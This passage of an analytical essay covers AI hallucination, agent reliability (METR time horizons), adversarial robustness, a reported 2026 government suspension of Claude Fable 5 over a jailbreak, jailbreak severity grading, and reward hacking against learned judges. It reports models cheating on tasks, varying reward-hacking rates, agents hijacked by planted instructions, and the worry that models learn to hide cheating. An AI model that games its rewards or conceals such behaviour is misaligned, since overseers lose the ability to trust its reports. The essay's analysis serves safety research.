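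Metaculus has one question directly about robustness, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, open since March 2019. It concerns attackers who are not limited to small changes. In 2025 the median answer of its 78 forecasters was 21 September 2026. That looks optimistic, because no classifier yet matches people even against attackers held to the 8/255 limit. The median is also a poor guide to what informed people believed in 2025. The combined forecast still gave a one-in-four chance to dates before 18 August 2024, which had already passed, so many of the forecasters had probably not updated their answers.

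## Using robustness to forecast hallucination and reliability

Reference-class forecasting predicts how a case will turn out from what happened in similar past cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind it after finding that people who plan a project from its own details usually underestimate its cost and duration. For a weakness in AI, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a set of past weaknesses that resemble the new one.
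2. Count how many of them closed within some period, such as five years.
3. Take that share as the starting forecast.
4. Adjust it for anything unusual about the new case.

It is hard to choose which past cases to compare hallucination with. It is a fault of neural networks, critics have called it permanent, and it loses companies customers. Each of these descriptions groups it with different past cases, which have a different record of being solved.

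A forecaster who is unsure can divide the weight between two sets. If gaps of one kind close with probability a and gaps of the other kind with probability b, and w is the weight on the first kind, the forecast is

P = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose that gaps of the kind that scaling closes disappear within five years 80% of the time, and that gaps of the kind that resists scaling do so 10% of the time. These rates are invented, because nobody has counted the real ones. The forecast chance that a gap disappears within five years is then 73% if the first class gets a weight of 0.9, and 31% if it gets a weight of 0.3. Lowering the 80% rate to 60% while keeping the weight at 0.9 still gives a forecast of 55%, so the choice of class matters more than a fairly large error in either class's rate.

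By Bayes' rule, lowering the weight from 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) to 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) would take evidence 21 times as likely for a resistant gap as for a closing one. Three independent features, each three times as common among resistant gaps as among closing ones, would be enough. One such feature would lower the forecast only from 73% to about 63%.

### Why language models state falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible false statement made with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

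Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to both stages of training. They prove that a base model, which has finished only the first stage, will make false statements even if everything in its training text is true.

The proof connects writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random falsehoods. A base model can take the test if it counts a statement as true whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods. Its error rate when writing is then at least

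2 × (error rate on the test) − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid replies, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies of statements above the threshold. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.005. If the model misjudges 10% of the birthday statements on the test, at least 19.5% of the birthday statements it writes will be false, less δ. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

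For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the proof gives a simpler estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next thing will be new. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in the training text.

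Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the question. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Better models can remove such errors, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

The proof does not show that hallucination is unavoidable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from stored answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable chatbots seem to their users, describes a stronger proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model hallucinates on some input. But they count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would apparently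 include "I don't know."

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

The second stage of training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers optimise models for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

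Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a guess on any of the other 30 is right 20% of the time. If one model guesses on those 30 and the other abstains, the first scores 76 and makes 24 false statements, while the second ranks lower with a score of 70 despite making none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know". In the example above, the guessing model's score drops from 76 to 4, while the other model's score stays at 70.

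Public benchmarks probably aren't the whole explanation, since a company could penalise false statements in its own training whatever the leaderboards reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the human raters who grade answers for training also contribute, because they often prefer confident, fluent answers, so a fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI found a related effect when it tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the model gave its answers matched its accuracy well before the second stage of training, and less well afterwards.

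Counts of false statements are hard to compare across model generations, because a model can lower its count by declining to answer more questions. It is easier to compare how well older and newer models recognise their own mistakes. The evidence below on AI agents covers models up to mid-2026.

### Errors that accumulate over long tasks

An agent that completes each step of a task correctly with probability s finishes n steps without a mistake with probability sⁿ. A success rate of 99% per step gives 37% over 100 steps, and 99.9% gives 90%. To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, the agent could fail on only about one step in 10,000.

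This assumes that every mistake ruins the task. An agent that fails 1% of its steps but checks its work and fixes nine out of ten mistakes has the same 90% success rate as one that fails 0.1% of them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures success on long tasks directly. It times skilled people, or estimates their times, on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Then it fits a curve for each model:

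probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 80%. Neither time horizon is the length of time an agent can work alone.

The table compares two Claude models released a year apart. The last row shows the newer model's results after METR (2026) changed the data to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed.

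| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | about 15 minutes | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with no failures on short tasks | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 |

In the published figures, the 50% horizon grew about 13-fold and the 80% horizon less than 5-fold. Occasional failures on very short tasks account for most of this apparent lag in reliability, as the last row shows. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail such tasks, so a few failures flatten it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. The failures are real and matter to anyone who wants to delegate small jobs, but they are weak evidence about how errors build up over hours of work.

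METR does not report 99% horizons. If the curves in the last two rows held at 99%, they would give horizons of about 20 seconds and about 4 minutes for the same model. METR (2026) estimates that measuring such horizons properly would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. In the same note, METR calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought", since it comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figure and is not an independent measurement. METR also notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating.

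Time-horizon estimates are also uncertain for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert links this to the model cheating on tasks.

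METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning tasks, although the horizons were growing at similar rates.

### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a random tenth, though both are 90% accurate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore measured reliability in four parts:

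- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness to rewording, broken tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent tried each task five times. In other runs, they reworded the instructions five ways or made tools fail with 20% probability.

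Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models broke the rules much less often. The most common breach was still a wrong charge or refund.

The results on confidence are the most relevant to hallucination. Calibration improved noticeably, so when an agent reports 80% confidence, it is now more likely to be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent can be well calibrated on average without giving its wrong answers lower confidence.

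Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Always succeeding and always failing both score 1, succeeding four times in five scores 0.36, and succeeding half the time scores 0. A model that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0. This formula could explain some of the apparent lack of progress in consistency, since better models have more tasks that they can sometimes complete.

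Rabanser and colleagues also caution that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and left out adversarial attacks. Their finding still supports the narrow claim that reliability has not followed automatically from accuracy. The average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

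### Four features compared with adversarial robustness

The table sets both gaps beside adversarial robustness. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Question | Hallucination | Failures on long tasks | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone search for the failures? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| Can the system check itself? | Partly | Often, if a test exists | Poorly |
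| Do retries help the user? | As a warning | On some tasks | No, they help the attacker |
| Does a failure give useful training data? | For admitting ignorance | If a program can grade the work | Mostly for similar attacks |

In earlier cases, the gaps that stayed open were best explained by people repeatedly searching for failures, and this mostly doesn't happen with hallucination and reliability. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure law wants a true answer and does not rewrite the question until the chatbot gets it wrong. Agents that read text from strangers are the exception, because anyone who can plant instructions in that text can also search for wording that makes the agent fail.

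Models have some ability to check themselves. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models can assess their own answers and are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A programming agent can also check its work by running its code. By contrast, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning gave no useful warning of the ring attack.

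Retries help less than the average success rate implies. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and varied on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 98% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, retries can't raise the share of tasks solved far beyond two thirds, and someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. Retries can also help detect hallucinations, since three different birthdays for one person show that the model is guessing, but they won't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

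Failures on long tasks can be very useful for training. METR notes that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, which also means that a benchmark of such tasks may overstate how well models do elsewhere. By contrast, correcting a model's mistake about one person's birthday doesn't help it learn anyone else's, though the model might learn a general habit of saying "I don't know" about obscure people.

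### The case for the resistant class

The strongest case for grouping these gaps with robustness is that general progress has barely narrowed them. Over 24 months, models became much more accurate, but Rabanser's measures of consistency hardly changed, and neither did discrimination on GAIA. Ordinary scaling likewise barely improves robust accuracy.

The failures may also never run out. A larger collection of text repeats some facts that used to appear once, but it also adds new people and events that appear only once. Each new fact needs its own correction, much as each repair to a Go program left other attacks open. A system that works through long tasks alone also needs a very low error rate, and nobody can yet measure rates that low.

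That case has two weaknesses. First, the lack of progress in consistency may come partly from the formula used to measure it. Second, facts that appear only once in the training data limit what a model can answer correctly, but it can still avoid hallucinating if it detects when it lacks an answer and abstains. The standard test of adversarial robustness doesn't give a classifier that option.

### The case for the closing class

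The best argument against this forecast is that hallucinations and reliability failures occur in ordinary use, where developers can collect them and train on them. METR's 80% time horizon grew more than fourfold in a year even on the less favourable reading, and METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Calibration has also improved. If agents make a tenth as many errors per step, their success rate on a long task can rise from 37% to about 90%, so steady progress on single steps brings large gains on long tasks.

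Developers have also not fully tried some known ways to address hallucination. They can change what they reward and let the model look things up. The obstacle is partly commercial, since users may prefer a confident answer to being told the model doesn't know.

Counting the four features in the table as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate how much hallucination and reliability differ from robustness, because the features are related. Retries help an attacker, and repairs fail to carry over, largely because someone is searching for failures. Even so, the absence of an attacker is evidence that both gaps belong to the closing class, and slow gains in reliability are not 21 times as likely under the resistant class.

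Driverless cars may be a better comparison than either extreme, since their average safety improved over many years while odd failures continued. Judging by that record, the hallucination and reliability gaps should narrow steadily, but the rare, serious failures should take more than five years to fix.

### Measurements that would decide it

**False statements at a fixed level of knowledge.** Researchers could ask successive models new questions about obscure facts, with a stated penalty for wrong answers, and record the shares they get right, get wrong and decline. If wrong answers fall tenfold while right answers hold steady, hallucination is one of the gaps that are closing. If wrong answers fall only because models also decline questions they used to get right, the models have become more cautious but no better at distinguishing what they know from what they don't.

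**Horizons at high reliability.** METR could measure 99% horizons with 1,200 varied tasks, 300 at each of four lengths. If the 99% horizon doubles about as fast as the 50% horizon, compounding errors are not a lasting barrier. METR expects the trends to be similar but has not been able to test this.

Comparing models' consistency on tasks that each model completes about 90% of the time would remove the effect of the formula. If reliability is improving, newer models should then fail on a small, recognisable set of tasks; otherwise, their failures should be random.

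A team could train a model to admit ignorance on medical questions, then test whether it also does so on law and local history. If it did, that would be better evidence that hallucination differs from adversarial robustness than another year of falling average hallucination rates, because image defences have repeatedly failed on kinds of change that their designers left out.

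## Whether transformative AI needs adversarial robustness

In 2016, Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns the AI's effect on society, not how it works. A system could meet it by automating most office work, or by speeding up research so much that the results changed everyone's lives.

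If neural networks remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, this could prevent anyone from building transformative AI, keep companies from deploying it widely, or make it dangerous. The evidence on each possibility is quite different.

### Research inside a laboratory

Fragility may show how little current networks understand, which is one reason to think it would prevent transformative AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR AI, describes the view that if today's systems offer only "a facsimile of intelligence", transformative AI is probably decades away and the weakness may disappear on its own by then. Gleave and colleagues find this plausible but are very unsure. KataGo is evidence against it, because the program was far stronger than any professional despite its blind spot.

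AI that does research could transform society without much adversarial robustness. A system doing research inside a company works mostly on the company's own code and data, takes instructions from employees, and gives its results to people who can test them. Few hostile people can choose what it reads. Developers could even train it on computers with no outside connection, although this is awkward if it has to learn from the wider world.

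By 2026, AI systems with known weaknesses were doing a good deal of the work that AI researchers do. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, though persistent attackers could usually hijack the model when it operated a computer's screen. Some of the research was on robustness itself. For example, a program that OpenAI had trained found the resignation-letter attack. *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI's models also helped develop its new AI chip.

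This evidence is limited because most of METR's tasks have a clear measure of success, and doing them well doesn't show that a system can choose a good research question. Laboratories also face attackers, since a research agent that searches the web can come across planted instructions. But a laboratory can restrict what its agents read more easily than a company can restrict what its customers send.

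In March 2023, Gleave and colleagues gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that nobody ever would. They counted the problem as solved if attackers could not practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always get 10% more out of a trade. These subjective estimates imply an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives before robustness is solved in this sense.

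They thought a solution might come after transformative AI, because so much money would then depend on vulnerable systems and because AI could do part of the research. Attackers would benefit from the same research, but defenders sometimes win for good. Codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades, and by 1999 they had broken the Data Encryption Standard of 1975, largely because its keys were short. Its successor from 2001 still appears to be secure. This is encouraging, though a chatbot lacks a cipher's exact definition of failure.

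### How institutions cope with people who can be fooled

Workers have never had to be impossible to deceive. Gleave and colleagues point out that some cult members have lost their possessions, their freedom and even their lives, although people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them. Small changes to pictures can also mislead people, though much less than they mislead undefended classifiers. Companies limit the damage from these weaknesses by capping what each employee can spend, requiring a second signature, auditing accounts and taking fraudsters to court. They could use the same measures with AI agents.

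Some of these protections depend on people differing from each other. Suppose a company needs two clerks to approve every payment, and a forged invoice fools each of them 5% of the time, independently. The invoice gets past both only 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 attempts. If both clerks are copies of one model, an invoice that fools the first will usually fool the second, so it gets past both almost 5% of the time, or nearly once in 20. Using models from two companies would help, but if the same attack works on both, as some did in Gray Swan's competition, it would help less than using two people.

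Deception is also becoming easier. The Center for AI Safety cites research in which AI models outperformed expert debaters at persuasion. If AI makes people easier to manipulate, the fact that people can be deceived becomes a weaker reason to tolerate the same fault in machines, and it becomes less safe to rely on a person to approve an agent's actions.

### Agents that deal with strangers

Office work often involves reading what strangers send, so an AI system that took over most of it would meet attackers all the time. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of such risks in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, planted instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company could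 reasonably give Gemini some work that it should not give Nemotron. But even at 2.3%, an agent with access to a company's bank account would need the restrictions on its actions that security engineers recommend.

Companies have deployed AI without waiting for adversarial robustness to be solved. The leading developers' revenue in 2025 far exceeded forecasts, although AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Wide use is therefore possible without robustness, at least where mistakes do little harm or a person checks the result. It is less clear that this holds for agents that work unattended, which would probably account for much of the economic effect. Most of the work that would test this has not yet moved to AI. Fable 5, the best model on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote projects, completed only 16.1% of them to a professional standard in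 mid-2026.

Gleave and colleagues also consider a future in which nobody solves robustness. Even an AI system with good intentions could then do harm if a hostile state tricked it. Countries might prevent this by threatening to retaliate, as they do with nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack is much harder to trace than a missile.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

For the most capable models, safeguards can also determine whether a company may release the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic described that model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use for defence. Everyone else got Fable 5, so the public release depended on its safeguards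 working.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak. Then the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report, which included one exploit that Fable 5 had written.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the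 law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a product over such a finding would, if made a general rule, "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

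The government's case is harder to reconstruct. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order. The Center for AI Safety reports that the government was concerned about the models' cybersecurity abilities, and that Amazon's discovery reportedly prompted the decision. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. He reportedly wrote to the company that it had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

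The facts Anthropic cited in its defence also partly explain the government's caution. Officials had a report that one safeguard had failed on a model with exceptional hacking ability, and they could not immediately know how extensive the failure was. But the order went much further than the reported problem, because it also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to trusted partners.

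The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added its new classifier, which CyberScoop expected to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive work. Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

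On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about cybersecurity. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Weak safeguards, or doubts about them, delayed two leading models within a month. The delays lasted weeks, which matters little to a forecast measured in years. Delays could be longer for a model with abilities that no weaker system can match, because the company could not argue that a bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic could switch its models off within hours, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

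### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic proposed one in the summer, and in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a similar draft. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities.

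| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run a mostly automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

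The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

Jailbreaks are rated by comparison with the tools that exist at the time, so the same jailbreak's rating can change. Anthropic illustrated this in its draft with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been rated serious, but it would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right, the bypass of June 2026 would also score 0 for capability gain.

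This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but the ratings are a poor measure of overall danger. As weaker and open-weight models improve, a given jailbreak scores lower even though attackers have better tools, so ratings could fall while the risk rises. A rating also depends on judgements about what other tools can do, and Anthropic, for one, would have to make those judgements when rating jailbreaks of its own product. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised people not to rely on the draft in the meantime.

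FAR.AI set a minimal standard for models rather than for jailbreaks. The standard lists publicly documented attacks that a leading model should withstand (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

### Training against a learned judge

So far the attacker has been a person or a program that a person wrote to attack. Gleave and colleagues argue that ordinary training can play the same role. Developers often train a language model with a judge, in three stages:

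1. People compare pairs of replies and say which is better.
2. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any reply a score.
3. The main model writes replies, and training adjusts its weights to raise the scores.

In the third stage, training changes the main model to raise the judge's score, much as an attacker changes a picture to raise an image classifier's loss. The judge is a neural network, so it gives some bad replies high scores, and training rewards the main model for finding them, even if the model doesn't intend to. Keeping the system off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the judge has to read the main model's replies to score them.

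Developers limit this by penalising the main model for drifting from its original behaviour. It then maximises

average score − β × D

where D, the KL divergence, measures how far its replies have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this rule writes a reply with a probability proportional to

p₀ × exp(r / β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of writing the reply and r is the judge's score. Suppose the original model writes some piece of gibberish once in a million replies, and the judge mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. With β at 2, the trained model writes it 0.015% of the time. With β at 1, it does so about 2% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 99.8%. Real training stops well short of this ideal and may never sample a reply this rare, but the example shows how a harmless error in the judge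 can come to dominate the model's replies once training optimizes hard enough for the score. Gleave and colleagues say that real judges give high scores to gibberish, which is one reason developers need the penalty.

The essay rates this risk as high when the main model trains on a learned judge's scores, and in scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. It rates the risk as lower when a model only imitates people, since it gains little by fooling anyone, and when a tool only inspects a finished model. But if a developer changes the training after a failed inspection and tries again, each new attempt is another chance to produce a problem the tool misses.

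### Reward hacking in 2026 models

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better.

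Gray Swan's tracker gives a wider comparison across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan sells services to AI developers, but it pays for these public tests itself and says it has full control over the findings.

These results support Gleave's argument only in part. Reward hacking is still common in some models more than three years after the essay, so general progress has not removed it. But rates differ enormously between models, which suggests that developers who work on the problem can greatly reduce it, much as they have made universal jailbreaks harder to find. The evaluations also don't isolate the cause. A coding agent that cheats may be exploiting a badly written test, which is much easier to fix than the errors of a neural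 network. And any such evaluation counts only the cheating that its designers recognise, so a model that had learned to fool its judges thoroughly could appear to cheat very little.

### Whether weak judges are dangerous

The main objection to Gleave's argument came from a reader in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. This reader argued that the judge only has to be right about the replies that the main model currently writes, not every possible reply. If people keep rating new replies during training, they will notice when the model starts to exploit an error, and the judge will learn from the correction. Developers would then need more human ratings if the judge were fragile, but its fragility would not make the final model unsafe. Larger models seem to need fewer ratings, so the problem should shrink.

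Gleave agreed up to a point, but thought the extra work might be enormous. If the judge learns little from each correction, people may have to correct almost every error separately, and may not manage to before the model exploits the next one. He also doubted that the drift penalty would be enough for models meant to outperform people. The penalty prevents a model from exploiting the judge by keeping it close to its original behaviour, but this may also prevent the model from learning much that the original could not do.

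They disagreed most about what happens when the judge makes a mistake. The reader expected such failures to be harmless, since a model that writes gibberish is just less useful, and its developer has a commercial reason to fix it early. Gleave was more worried that rewarding bad behaviour would give the model a tendency to work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that tendency or only teach the model to hide it better.

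The 2026 figures cannot settle this, because they measure how often models cheat in tests, not whether training has taught any of them to hide it. They are relevant to the reader's point about commercial incentives, which seem to have worked better at OpenAI and Anthropic than at some other developers.

One way around the problem raised in the discussion was direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains the main model on people's comparisons without a separate judge. Gleave suspected that this would make the problem harder to see without removing it. He suggested instead that developers train for a while against the judge, have people rate the results, improve the judge, then return the main model to its earlier state and repeat the training. The final model would then rarely have earned a reward for the wrong behaviour. The extra time this takes compared with ordinary training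 would be one measure of how much a fragile judge hinders developers.

Another commenter pointed out that fragility can be useful. If an AI system had secretly broken into a company's servers, investigators might be able to jailbreak it into confessing. A system that had made itself fully robust would be harder to question. The commenter still thought that solving robustness would do more good than harm.
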